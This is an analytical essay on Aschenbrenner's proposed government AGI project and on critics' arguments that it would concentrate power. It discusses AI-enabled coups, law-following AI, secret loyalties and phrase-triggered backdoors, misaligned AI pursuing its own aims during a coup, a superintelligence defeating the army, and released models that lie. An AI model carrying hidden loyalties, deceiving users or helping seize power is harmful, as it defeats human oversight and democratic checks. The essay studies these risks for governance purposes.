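# Aschenbrenner's government AGI project and the objection that it would concentrate power

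## What is "The Project", and what is the argument for it?

"The Project" is Leopold Aschenbrenner's name for a US government-led effort to build superintelligence, which he expects to begin by 2027 or 2028. He set out the idea in *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays published online on 4 June 2024. He models it on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs.

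Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated top of his class at Columbia University at 19, and worked at OpenAI on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2025) recounts that OpenAI fired him and that his essays went viral about two months later. By then he was setting up an investment firm focused on AI, so he stood to profit if AI advanced as quickly as he forecast, though not obviously if the state took it over, as he also forecast. His hedge fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. The series runs to about 50,000 words and contains a good deal of what Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called "speculation and projection", but it found readers in Washington. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan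 Project for superintelligence, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure one, says the idea entered the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people across nearly all fields. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly all fields. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will soon follow AGI because of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The "labs" are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

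In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates the size of the automated research force. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour to run. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (fragments of words) from one of OpenAI's better models, so those chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output matches the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024.

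Aschenbrenner guesses that research would then go ten times faster, enough to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He does not claim a millionfold speed-up, because all those researchers would need the same limited supply of chips to run their experiments, which he calls the most important bottleneck. The figure is a judgement, backed by conversations with colleagues and some rough growth economics, and much of the case for The Project depends on it. If AI systems took fifteen years to go from AGI to superintelligence, courts, regulators and competitors would have time to adjust.

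### The argument, premise by premise

Situational Awareness argues for state control in *IV. The Project*, drawing on its earlier chapters for support. The argument can be summarized as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology. Aschenbrenner's main illustration, in Situational Awareness' *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, is the Gulf War of 1991. The US-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers over Iraq, but its equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If superintelligent researchers compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, he reasons, a lead of one to three years would open a gap of that size, and in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might do it. A lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals is a decisive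 strategic advantage. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the comparison leaves out the rival that matters most. For a nuclear-armed enemy he has only conjecture to offer: sensors that find hidden submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, interceptors by the thousand.

2. Private labs cannot keep model weights from hostile states. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A state that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion of its own, however far behind it had been. In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner points out that Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance against the most capable states. He also cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out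 private effort, and that it would take more or less a government project to push the odds below 10%. Labs have improved since. In *Security*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing the second of five security levels and moving into the third; the fifth is for the priority target of a state. That still supports the premise. Whether the government would do better is less clear, and Aschenbrenner's own list of espionage successes includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

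3. A lab chief who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government. He imagines the systems hacking military networks and elections, talking generals round, and paying people to make bioweapons. The chief executive would not even need willing staff, since AI would have replaced most of them. An unvetted employee might do the same. Aschenbrenner compares this to handing a businessman the nuclear arsenal, and notes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. The trouble is that nothing in this premise is peculiar to businessmen. If command of superintelligence is enough to overthrow the government, it is also enough for capture: a leader or small group using a government AGI project to escape legal limits or seize lasting control.

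4. Commercial rivalry would rush the dangerous period. Aschenbrenner thinks that controlling systems much smarter than people is a solvable problem that nobody has yet solved. Solving it may mean stopping for some months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which he describes as spending some of the lead. A lab that stops alone simply loses its place. The pressure on competing developers or states to move faster and spend less on safety goes by the name of race dynamics, and he expects a merged effort to remove it among Western labs. Between countries the pressure would remain, and there his answer is a large lead: two years would leave room for caution, two months none.

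5. Regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion. He grants that it might suit a world in which AI develops gradually. In the world he expects, the situation changes every week, and he gives an example of the decisions involved. Tests of whether the newest system is safe have come back ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help to settle the matter, but intelligence reports say that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. No standards body could handle that. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him when the series came out, asked whether a government project would not be just as bureaucratic. In Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) the reply is that the period will be more like a war, and will depend on "a sane chain of command". This describes what the job would require. It gives no reason to think that a government project would have it.

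6. So the state must take charge. Only a government, on this view, can guard the weights, hold the chain of command, slow down when safety requires it, and enforce a non-proliferation regime on other countries.

Aschenbrenner says that security alone is "in some sense" sufficient to make the government project necessary, so the other premises would only reinforce the case. But all five describe what goes wrong when private companies build superintelligence on their own. If true, they rule out that option, and he concludes by elimination that The Project is "the only sane one" of the options available. This works only if he has considered every option, and he considers just private labs as they were in 2024, open-source release and conventional regulation. In the interview, Patel raised another, in which several companies carry on separately, the government helps to secure them all, and each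 consults the White House before a large training run. Aschenbrenner responded by asking whether the head of Anthropic would then be the one disabling Chinese data centres. The question is fair, but it bears more on who should use such a weapon than on how many organisations should build the models.

### What the government would run

Aschenbrenner expects a looser arrangement than the uniformed officers and government laboratories that the Manhattan Project comparison suggests, though he does not rule them out. The cloud companies, the labs and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the Department of Defense would deal with it much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would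 move to a secure site. When he spoke to Patel, he preferred the example of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the US government placed huge advance orders for Covid vaccines and left private firms to develop them.

He stresses how much this leaves in private hands. Companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one, so by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, he says, his version of The Project is "unprecedentedly privatized". But premise 3 is about who makes the decisions, which private ownership doesn't settle. Lockheed has private shareholders, yet the Pentagon decides what happens to the fighter jets. Merging the leading Western AGI efforts into one is centralisation, which is different from government oversight of several efforts and could happen through a joint venture, without nationalisation.

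Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to return to private companies once "the initial peril has passed", while the government keeps the military applications for good. This would follow the pattern of earlier military technology. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers for the military and then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner, and civilian nuclear power followed the bomb. Aschenbrenner gives no test for when the peril has passed and does not say who would judge it. Patel objected that Boeing needed customers after the war, whereas the members of a project that already had robot factories and decades of new science might need nothing from anyone outside it. Aschenbrenner answered that he did not know how distribution would work, and that it would be "rough".

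Aschenbrenner also wants to involve other countries. An inner coalition of democracies would pool resources, and an outer group of countries would share the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. He counts the inner coalition, along with Congress and the courts, among the checks on the government's power.

### The timetable

| Period | What Aschenbrenner expects |
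|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and brings large technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026/27 | Officials in Washington ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project gets under way |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |

Aschenbrenner expects the United States to neglect AI for a long time and then mobilise suddenly and clumsily, a pattern he takes from Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in American public life was taking the virus seriously; within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The trigger for AI might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have been inside the labs. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein's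 letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner claims that The Project will happen and that it is the least bad option. He says twice in the chapter that his main claim is the first, descriptive one, and he told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about whether a government project would be good.

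The chapter also advocates the project, though Aschenbrenner says his claim is descriptive. Just before he first says so, he spends several sentences on why "we will need the government", and ends by remarking that this holds whichever administration is in office. One section is headed "Why The Project is the only way". Later he turns the prediction into advice, writing that if the government project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials would have time to secure the labs and prepare. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reasonably says that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

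Some of this slippage is built into the argument, because the prediction and the recommendation both rest on the premises that superintelligence is a decisive weapon and that private labs cannot guard it. Officials in Washington only have to believe them for the prediction to come true, but the recommendation is sound only if the premises are true and the government would handle the job better than the alternatives. Evidence that the government is getting involved would therefore support the prediction but not the recommendation.

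Aschenbrenner recommends a government project but is "not confident" that it would be competent to manage the intelligence explosion, only that start-ups would be worse. He calls its competence perhaps the most important open variable, and he includes in this the question of how checks and balances would work, which has received "scarcely any attention". These are large gaps in a case for putting the most powerful weapon ever made under one chain of command. "Inevitable" also needs a qualification, which he gives in Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts*, where he says that the whole series is his single most likely scenario and that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of it wrong.

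A forecast like this can also help bring about what it predicts. The chapter compares AI labs to private nuclear arsenals, which is a clear case of securitisation, or presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable.

Critics have raised three objections. First, constitutional checks might no longer restrain a government once superintelligence can do the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers it now depends on. Second, merging the labs would remove rival centres of power and so increase power concentration, meaning a shift of AI capability, money and force to fewer people who are harder to restrain. Third, the United States could choose not to start a national project, and starting one might provoke China into the race the project is supposed to win.

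## Would constitutional checks restrain a government that has superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner thinks constitutional checks would still restrain the government, because they always have. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lived institutions over newly designed ones. American checks and balances have lasted more than 200 years, through several technological revolutions. The US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, or seize power, and it has not tried. In Situational Awareness' *The Project*, he credits constitutions, courts, norms and a common dedication to liberal democracy, and gives the example of generals refusing illegal orders. The labs have no such record, and the one test of their governance that he mentions went badly.

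Aschenbrenner takes nuclear weapons as his model of how a country controls a terrible weapon at home. Americans rely on one chain of command and the laws around it to restrain the government's arsenal, rather than letting each state or company have its own. He told Patel it was an enormous achievement of civilisation that the government has "the biggest guns", and compared this to the Landfrieden of the Holy Roman Empire, a public peace under which neighbouring towns took their quarrels to a court instead of fighting.

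He would add some checks for The Project itself. Congress would control the money, and the Senate would confirm the key officials. The courts and the First Amendment would still apply. The inner coalition of democracies would follow the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it on each other, or on anyone else unless both agreed. The AI systems would follow the constitution.

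The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for relying on Congress's control of funding or on allies as checks. Congress paid for it largely without knowing what it was, and even the vice president did not know about it, which is why Aschenbrenner wants Senate confirmation this time. The United States also cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, after the war ended. Congress and the allies would have the most influence while The Project still needed their money and chips, so the danger would come once it no longer did.

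### The exchange with Patel

Patel first asked whether Aschenbrenner would still want a national project if China were not a competitor and the only rivals were countries like Iran and North Korea, far behind. Aschenbrenner said he would, for the sake of security, though he allowed that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious competitor, the government could have done less. Patel then asked what the point was of beating an authoritarian system by giving the most important technology in history to a top-down government, which already has a monopoly on violence. He preferred to let companies deploy it widely and keep one another in balance.

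Aschenbrenner doubted that there would be a balance of power. He argued that the computers would cost so much that only two or three companies could compete, and one of them might be six months ahead. Patel pointed out that an industrial fertiliser manufacturer has enough explosive material to have destroyed ancient Rome, yet does not attack Washington. Aschenbrenner replied that the manufacturer cannot overthrow the US government, but a company with superintelligence quite plausibly can.

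Patel turned this round. Whatever lets a chief executive stage a coup would let a president stage one too, and he named Donald Trump as the likeliest president in 2025. He spoke of a matrix, which looks like this when written out:

| | Private labs | Government project |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, one developer a year ahead | Dangerous: a chief executive could stage a coup | Also dangerous: a president could stage a coup |
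| Slower progress | Better: several companies balance one another | Worse: the state alone holds the technology, and nationalisation is hard to reverse |

Patel claimed that the government project is not obviously better in any row of the table. That is right, but the top row is a tie, and Aschenbrenner can cite the record of American institutions in the government project's favor. When he did, Patel replied that the balance between private and public power had also held for hundreds of years. Aschenbrenner thought it had held because the government was the stronger party. He also expected fewer rogue employees in a government project, since the national security state has spent decades guarding nuclear weapons.

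Patel then urged waiting because, he said, nationalisation is a "one-way function" and nobody yet knew whether progress would be fast or slow. By this stage he granted that Aschenbrenner might have a point if superintelligence came within a year of AGI. Aschenbrenner answered that the government would not step in until the situation was clear, and would probably be late. This addresses the worry about acting too soon, but not the worry that nationalisation would be hard to reverse. Courts and legislatures also find nationalisation hardest to supervise when it happens during an emergency.

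The record of American institutions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Patel pointed out that they have come close to breaking several times, and that dictatorship has been the norm in human history. Inferring from their survival that they are safe is like inferring from 80 years without a nuclear war that the risk of one was always low. Aschenbrenner said, "They've held up." They have, and two centuries without a coup are decent evidence that the risk in an average year was small. But governments needed people in all those years, and a government with superintelligence might not.

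In an argument about rifles, Patel said he thought armed citizens make tyranny harder, and cited Vietnam and Afghanistan. Aschenbrenner replied that the government could crush them, since it "could just nuke the whole country", but that would leave the dictator with no country to rule. One of Mowshowitz's readers made much the same point against the analogy between nuclear weapons and superintelligence. A bomb can destroy or frighten people, but some will refuse to give in, and whoever holds it remains open to infiltration and sabotage. A superintelligence that obeys its owner can also do the work of governing. Sole possession of nuclear weapons has never allowed a president to govern without the cooperation of the governed, so the fact that presidents have not abused them in this way is little evidence of what they would do with a technology that might allow it.

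### Who has to obey

In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of what Aschenbrenner said but found the passage on checks and balances oddly lacking in sobriety. In his view, the point of superintelligence is that "previous power relationships will stop mattering". He asked whether Congress and the courts would have the keys to the system, and how they would check anyone if they did not. The reader who objected to the nuclear analogy added that "the government" is a collection of individuals, some with monstrous incentives, and that the arrangement stops working once any part has unchecked power.

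*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, explains why the old relationships mattered, which Mowshowitz does not spell out. A government relies on its army, police and intelligence services to keep power. If it mistreats them or the population they come from too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. The threat of mass protest also restrains it. AI weakens both restraints by supplying military units that need no soldiers and surveillance good enough to break up unrest before it grows. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, calls such restraints implicit guardrails, and notes that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to carry them out.

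Suppose a president loses an election and decides to stay in office. Today he needs a defence secretary who will pass on the order and generals who will plan the operation. He also needs thousands of soldiers to surround the Capitol and face the crowds, police who will not intervene, technicians to shut down networks, and officials who will go on collecting taxes for a ruler they know is illegitimate. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. If the plan needs 1,000 people, fails as soon as one of them refuses or talks, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, its chance of success is about 1 in 23,000.

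If AI systems do the planning, fly the drones, watch the streets and handle the paperwork, the president needs only five people who can give those systems orders. If each again has a 1% chance of refusing, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real coups survive some refusals, and people's decisions are not independent, since they watch one another before choosing a side. Still, a president with these systems has a far easier job, even though the constitution is unchanged.

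This changes the meaning of Aschenbrenner's best example, the US military, which "could" seize power only in the sense that more than a million people could all decide to. The generals he cites, who refuse illegal orders, are people too. Constitutional checks have their Burkean record largely because of such people, and AI might replace them.

Aschenbrenner himself provides the premise for this objection in Situational Awareness, where the rebellious lab chief needs no willing staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally before releasing them, describes a similar case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. It notes that older coups required many conspirators, but a coup by this group would not.

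The same seems true of The Project, which would run the same sort of systems with the same automated staff. Its core team would work in seclusion, under constant monitoring, and outsiders would have less chance of noticing a plot than they would at a company. Aschenbrenner could reply that a government is much larger than a lab, and that armed forces, agencies and courts full of human beings would surround the project. They would for a while, but he also expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he told Patel that only the government would get to build robot armies. The more The Project succeeds, the fewer outsiders a plotter would have to persuade.

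Someone other than the president could also seize power. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to keep it. When the president sends the army, the superintelligence defeats it, and the programme ignores a law passed by Congress. A commenter thought "strong default" was too strong, because the scenario requires one actor to gain uncontested control before anyone can respond. The commenter expected a messier struggle that would leave more of democracy intact. That doubt is reasonable, but it depends on how fast one actor pulls ahead, and Aschenbrenner's whole case for The Project assumes that this happens very fast.

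### Tanks in San Francisco

Another of Mowshowitz's readers questioned whether superintelligence would bring political power so directly. The reader doubted that the scientists at Los Alamos could have used the first atomic bomb to force President Truman to share it with the Soviet Union, as many of them wished, because they depended on an enormous uranium industry that they did not control, and the army guarded their gates. A lab with superintelligence would similarly depend on power stations, chip factories and a trillion-dollar computing cluster. If tanks rolled into San Francisco, the lab would need drones to stop them, and AI companies do not usually have drone factories. The reader granted that a system might persuade or hack the right people quickly enough, but thought this far from obvious.

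On the whole this helps Patel and the other critics. It weakens the claim that a lab chief could overthrow the government, which is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for having The Project. It would also help against a disloyal programme director, whose data centres need the same electricity as anyone else's. It is much less reassuring about a president who captures The Project, because the president already commands the military. In the interview Aschenbrenner himself describes a period after superintelligence arrives and before the robot factories exist, when a cruise missile could destroy the cluster. A government could use those months to force a rebellious company to obey. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, a LessWrong post, complains that people in the field treat AI companies as the only players and governments as passive background.

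### The private alternative has the same flaw

Private labs would not be safe either. A company that held superintelligence for long enough to build its own factories would also no longer need human cooperation, and it would have no Senate, inspectors general or elections to restrain it. An AI that could get round the constitution could certainly get round a board of directors. Aschenbrenner repeatedly replied to Patel that the "crazy bet" is trusting a chief executive.

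Zvi accepts this side of the argument entirely. He writes that if you keep the superintelligence, "you are now the government", and you will not stay a private actor for long. There will be a government of some kind, and he wants the existing one to do at least enough to stop a lab from replacing it. So his objection does not support leaving the labs alone. It does undermine the idea that handing the system to the state settles who controls it, because the official in charge of it can become a new government just as a chief executive can.

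Mowshowitz put rough numbers on this in a follow-up, *The Leopold Model*, though he calls them "spitballing". He gives about a 75% chance that things turn out well if researchers have fully solved the problem of making superintelligence do what its operators want, and can study it safely before using it widely. If things do turn out well, he puts the chance of institutions like today's surviving anywhere from 5%, on the stricter readings of Aschenbrenner's claim, to perhaps 50% for some recognisable system of voting and law. Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft of the essay, and its summary of his position still has the AI following the constitution and the separation of powers.

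### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Aschenbrenner suggested to Patel that if AI takes over the soldier's job, perhaps it can also take over the soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. Mowshowitz wrote that this "absolutely will not work", even if the engineering succeeded, but left readers to work out why. Lawyers have since developed the idea in more detail than either of them.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that designers should make AI agents obey the law. They define these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. In an article for Lawfare, they say that before an agent does high-stakes government work, its makers should train it to refuse any action that breaks a core set of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law. They fear the "AI henchman", which O'Keefe described on a Lawfare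 podcast as an agent that is perfectly loyal and willing to break the law. Their proposal is modelled on the ordinary law of agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which reviews the proposal, explains that this law assumes human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, whatever their principal wants.

Law has some advantages over ethics here. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points out that it comes from a small number of authoritative texts, is usually more precise than a moral principle, and has procedures for settling disputes. A refusal also stops the illegal act in advance, whereas a court usually rules afterwards and needs somebody to enforce its judgment. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers ways to punish AI agents, such as disabling them or confiscating their assets, and finds difficulties with all of them. It sees more promise in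 agents with an "internal point of view", which would treat the law as binding in itself. They would comply even when nobody could punish them, and might respect the spirit of a law as well as its letter. Nobody can easily punish a president who controls the police either, so the restraint has to work without sanctions.

But a government can do great harm lawfully. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when people do them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent apply poorly to machines. Police may lawfully watch a public street, for example, but AI could extend that surveillance to everybody. Laws can also change. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it, and a system trained only to obey the statutes in force would have complied. To justify a coup,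 our imaginary president would say that the election was fraudulent and that emergency powers applied, and the system would have to decide whom to believe before any court had ruled.

Soldiers also have their own consciences, so a conspirator who wants them to follow an illegal order has to win over a great many of them. The law-following machines that replace them could all be copies of one model with the same weights. All of the copies would refuse the order if the training worked, which is better than an army, but none would if somebody had altered the model.

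Much then depends on whoever trains the system. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* presents a system that refuses to violate civil liberties as one of the few ways liberal democracy might survive, in the hope that the trainers will not yet be powerful enough to escape oversight while they are building it. Laws could require them to open the process to auditors, but according to the essay, it is unclear how such laws would work or who would enforce them. The Project would make oversight harder because the security measures Aschenbrenner wants against spies would also keep out most of the people who might notice a tampered model. Inspectors with security clearances who answer to Congress and the courts could provide some oversight, provided that they could examine the training and compare the approved weights with those in use.

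Even an honestly trained system that could refuse the president and resist being replaced would to that extent be in charge, and the essay accepts that control would then rest with the AI itself. The essay also raises the risk that the system might preserve liberal democracy so faithfully that nobody could ever improve on it. A system that can refuse orders but lets its operators retrain it avoids both problems, but it is only as reliable as the rules about who may retrain it.

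The risk of losing control of the AI gives would-be dictators a selfish reason to hesitate. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of how a small group could use AI to seize power, observed that the leader of such a coup has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to keep it under control. An AI with aims of its own could use the coup to pursue them. That risk might deter a careful conspirator, but not one who trusted the AI or expected to go to prison otherwise.

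Law-following AI is therefore a better remedy than Mowshowitz's dismissal suggests, but it has to be adopted early. Congress can insist on it while The Project still needs appropriations, and courts can enforce it while officers still carry out court orders. Aschenbrenner expects the government to get involved late and run a crash programme, which would leave little time to agree on which orders AI systems should refuse.

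## Would one project concentrate more power than several?

A government with superintelligence might escape the control of its courts and officials but still face other organisations with AI nearly as good as its own. The Project would merge the leading AI organisations. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also worked on the study of AI-enabled coups, examined the effects of such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to superintelligence, published the paper. Davidson and Hadshar define centralisation as only one Western project doing pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

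### How a merger would concentrate power

A merger would put the chips, money and researchers of several labs in one project. It would also leave fewer people outside the project with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Competing labs have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems. They also have much more reason than a sole developer to reassure customers that their systems serve the public and not just the lab that built them.

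A rival might, for example, catch a secret loyalty, which is a hidden bias in an AI system towards its developers or some small group. The system might give advice that slightly favours the group, or it might have a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes it obey whoever knows it. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably install such a loyalty undetected more easily, because most of the people skilled enough to find it would work for the project.

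Rivals can only partly audit each other, though. They can question a competitor's released model but usually can't see its weights, and a well-hidden trigger could go undetected even after extensive questioning. The paper also concedes that fierce competition might make loyalties easier to install, since it gives a chief executive an excuse to skip internal checks. Still, a government department that buys from two companies can have one company's model check the other's work. If every automated soldier and clerk came from one developer, a single act of tampering could affect all of them.

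The public would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell better products, sooner and at lower prices, while a sole project could keep its best systems to itself. A LessWrong commenter objected that a monopolist would want to sell because it could charge so much. One of the authors replied that it could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and use the strongest ones to extend its lead. Another commenter thought people could simply wait a few years. The authors worry about the balance of power during those years, when only some people would have the technology.

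Finally, a single project would be closer to the executive. The president has limited time, so the White House can involve itself more closely in each project when there are fewer of them. The project would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. The Project would clearly be close to the executive, since Aschenbrenner wants a chain of command.

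Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure centralisation would be good.

### What would outsiders have to trade?

Access to AGI also affects people's bargaining power. Patel imagined private companies releasing AGI as they developed it, so that McDonald's, JP Morgan and start-ups all had AGI workers and the benefits spread as they did in the Industrial Revolution. When superintelligence arrived, people throughout the economy would own things worth buying. If a closed project kept AGI to itself during those years, everyone else would still have a pre-AGI economy, and the project's owners might have no reason to trade with them.

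Aschenbrenner first questioned whether outsiders have this kind of leverage over the government even today. Patel answered that they do, because they have capital the government wants. Aschenbrenner also expected AI to be widely available under a government project. He thought companies such as Meta could openly release models two years behind the best, perhaps with the most dangerous abilities restricted. Civilian uses would come later, as they did at Boeing.

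If research goes ten times faster during an intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner guesses, a two-year-old model could be twenty years behind in algorithms, close to the equipment gap that he thinks decided the Gulf War. People with the older model might be far richer than they are now and still have nothing the project needed. The Boeing comparison also has a timing problem. Patel noted that civilian nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb, whereas AI's civilian and military uses would become possible at the same time. Aschenbrenner had no answer on distribution and again asked what the alternative was.

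A company that reached superintelligence alone wouldn't need customers any more than a government would, so this argument supports having several developers, whoever owns them. Even several developers might end up trading mostly with one another. Patel's remedy therefore depends on AI spreading through the economy before any developer stops needing the rest of the economy. A slower intelligence explosion would leave more time for that.

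### The case for a single project

Competition among several private labs might not last, because computing clusters are expensive and Aschenbrenner thinks one lab might have a six-month lead. If two or three labs did keep pace with each other, he expects "a crazy race" in which each develops its own weapons.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects but see no reason it must fall to one. A second project matters a great deal, because one competitor may be enough to expose a fraud or undercut a price. A stronger objection to relying on competition is that one company could have a six-month lead, which at Aschenbrenner's pace would be worth about five years of progress. Davidson and Hadshar propose that outsiders oversee the leader and that it be required to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It would also have to sell competitors the weights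 of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. They think such rules could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, but the government would have to impose them while it was still stronger than the company.

Aaron Scher, commenting on LessWrong, gave an argument for having fewer projects that he thought was missing from the paper. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what people intend, and some are misaligned. More projects mean more draws. He thinks one bad draw does more harm than a good one can prevent, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them. In his view, an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

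Scher gives 5% as an example of the risk in one draw. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system rises as follows:

| Draws | Chance of at least one misaligned system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 26% |

Labs that share methods would tend to make the same mistakes, so having several labs would increase the risk by less than if their mistakes were independent. A single project would also take a new risk each time it trained a stronger model. Merging the labs reduces the risk only if the merged project trains fewer models, or trains them more carefully, than the labs would have separately. Scher does want the project to stop and inspect each model.

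Hadshar replied that each additional project is also another attempt at alignment, so going from one to two or three might not be harmful overall. She also worries more about a misaligned system with no equals than about one in a world with powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and argued that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible lab might share a method of alignment that works on stronger models, or find convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power. It might also show that safe development can be profitable, which would leave the other labs without an excuse for neglecting safety.

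Scher was sceptical, because sharing such a method would give competitors valuable secrets and he had seen no race to the top on safety. Davidson said he would still prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40% chance of solving it. But with the five projects, three misaligned systems would certainly exist. Whether that is better than a 60% chance that the only superintelligence is misaligned depends on whether two aligned systems can contain three misaligned ones, and neither Scher nor Davidson could settle that. Davidson did concede that the advantage of having some good projects among several could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. A monopoly is also most dangerous when AI is superhuman, so the arguments for one project and for several get stronger at about the same time.

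They also disagreed about regulation. Scher said that rules strict enough to control who trains which models amount to centralisation anyway. Davidson distinguished regulation from centralisation, which seems right, because a regulator that can stop everyone's training doesn't necessarily own a superintelligence. They returned to the subject after several companies had released models that, in Scher's words, "blatantly lie", and customers, including Scher, had used them anyway. Both now had less faith in consumer pressure. Davidson had also become more worried about racing, and he thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

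The chance that a project goes wrong also depends on how competently it is run. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Xavier O'Rourke argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about things such as hiring, data and debugging, and that a sole project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors. He was writing about speed, but bad management is unlikely to make a project safer.

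### Does security require a merger?

Aschenbrenner claims that security alone makes The Project necessary. He told Patel that a lab facing the full force of Chinese espionage would need a cluster cut off from outside networks, intense vetting of staff and hardware, and "basically" a military base. Davidson and Hadshar reply that the government could provide this protection to several companies, or require them to buy it. They say the companies would have strong commercial reasons to comply, but admit that auditing them might be hard. Aschenbrenner comes close to accepting that the government could protect several companies when he says that "at the very least" intelligence agencies will need to run security for the labs.

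Having several labs still gives hackers several chances to steal. Scher supposed that hackers have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If they had to divide their effort among three projects, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of robbing at least one would be 70%. The chance against each would have to fall to about 21% for the overall risk to match that of a single project. Scher says the numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a theft from any of the three would be equally bad, but it shows that having several projects could make a theft more likely even if each is harder to rob.

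A second commenter made the same point about the weakest link. One of the authors agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but said that what matters is whether several could be secure enough. The author expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of the five security levels, and perhaps the fifth, though no one has tested this. A merged project might also have more staff to vet than the separate labs combined. For example, three labs with 100 employees each have 300 people to vet, while a national project might have 1,000. It might also attract heavier and earlier attacks. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would do more to protect the weights from weaker thieves than from China.

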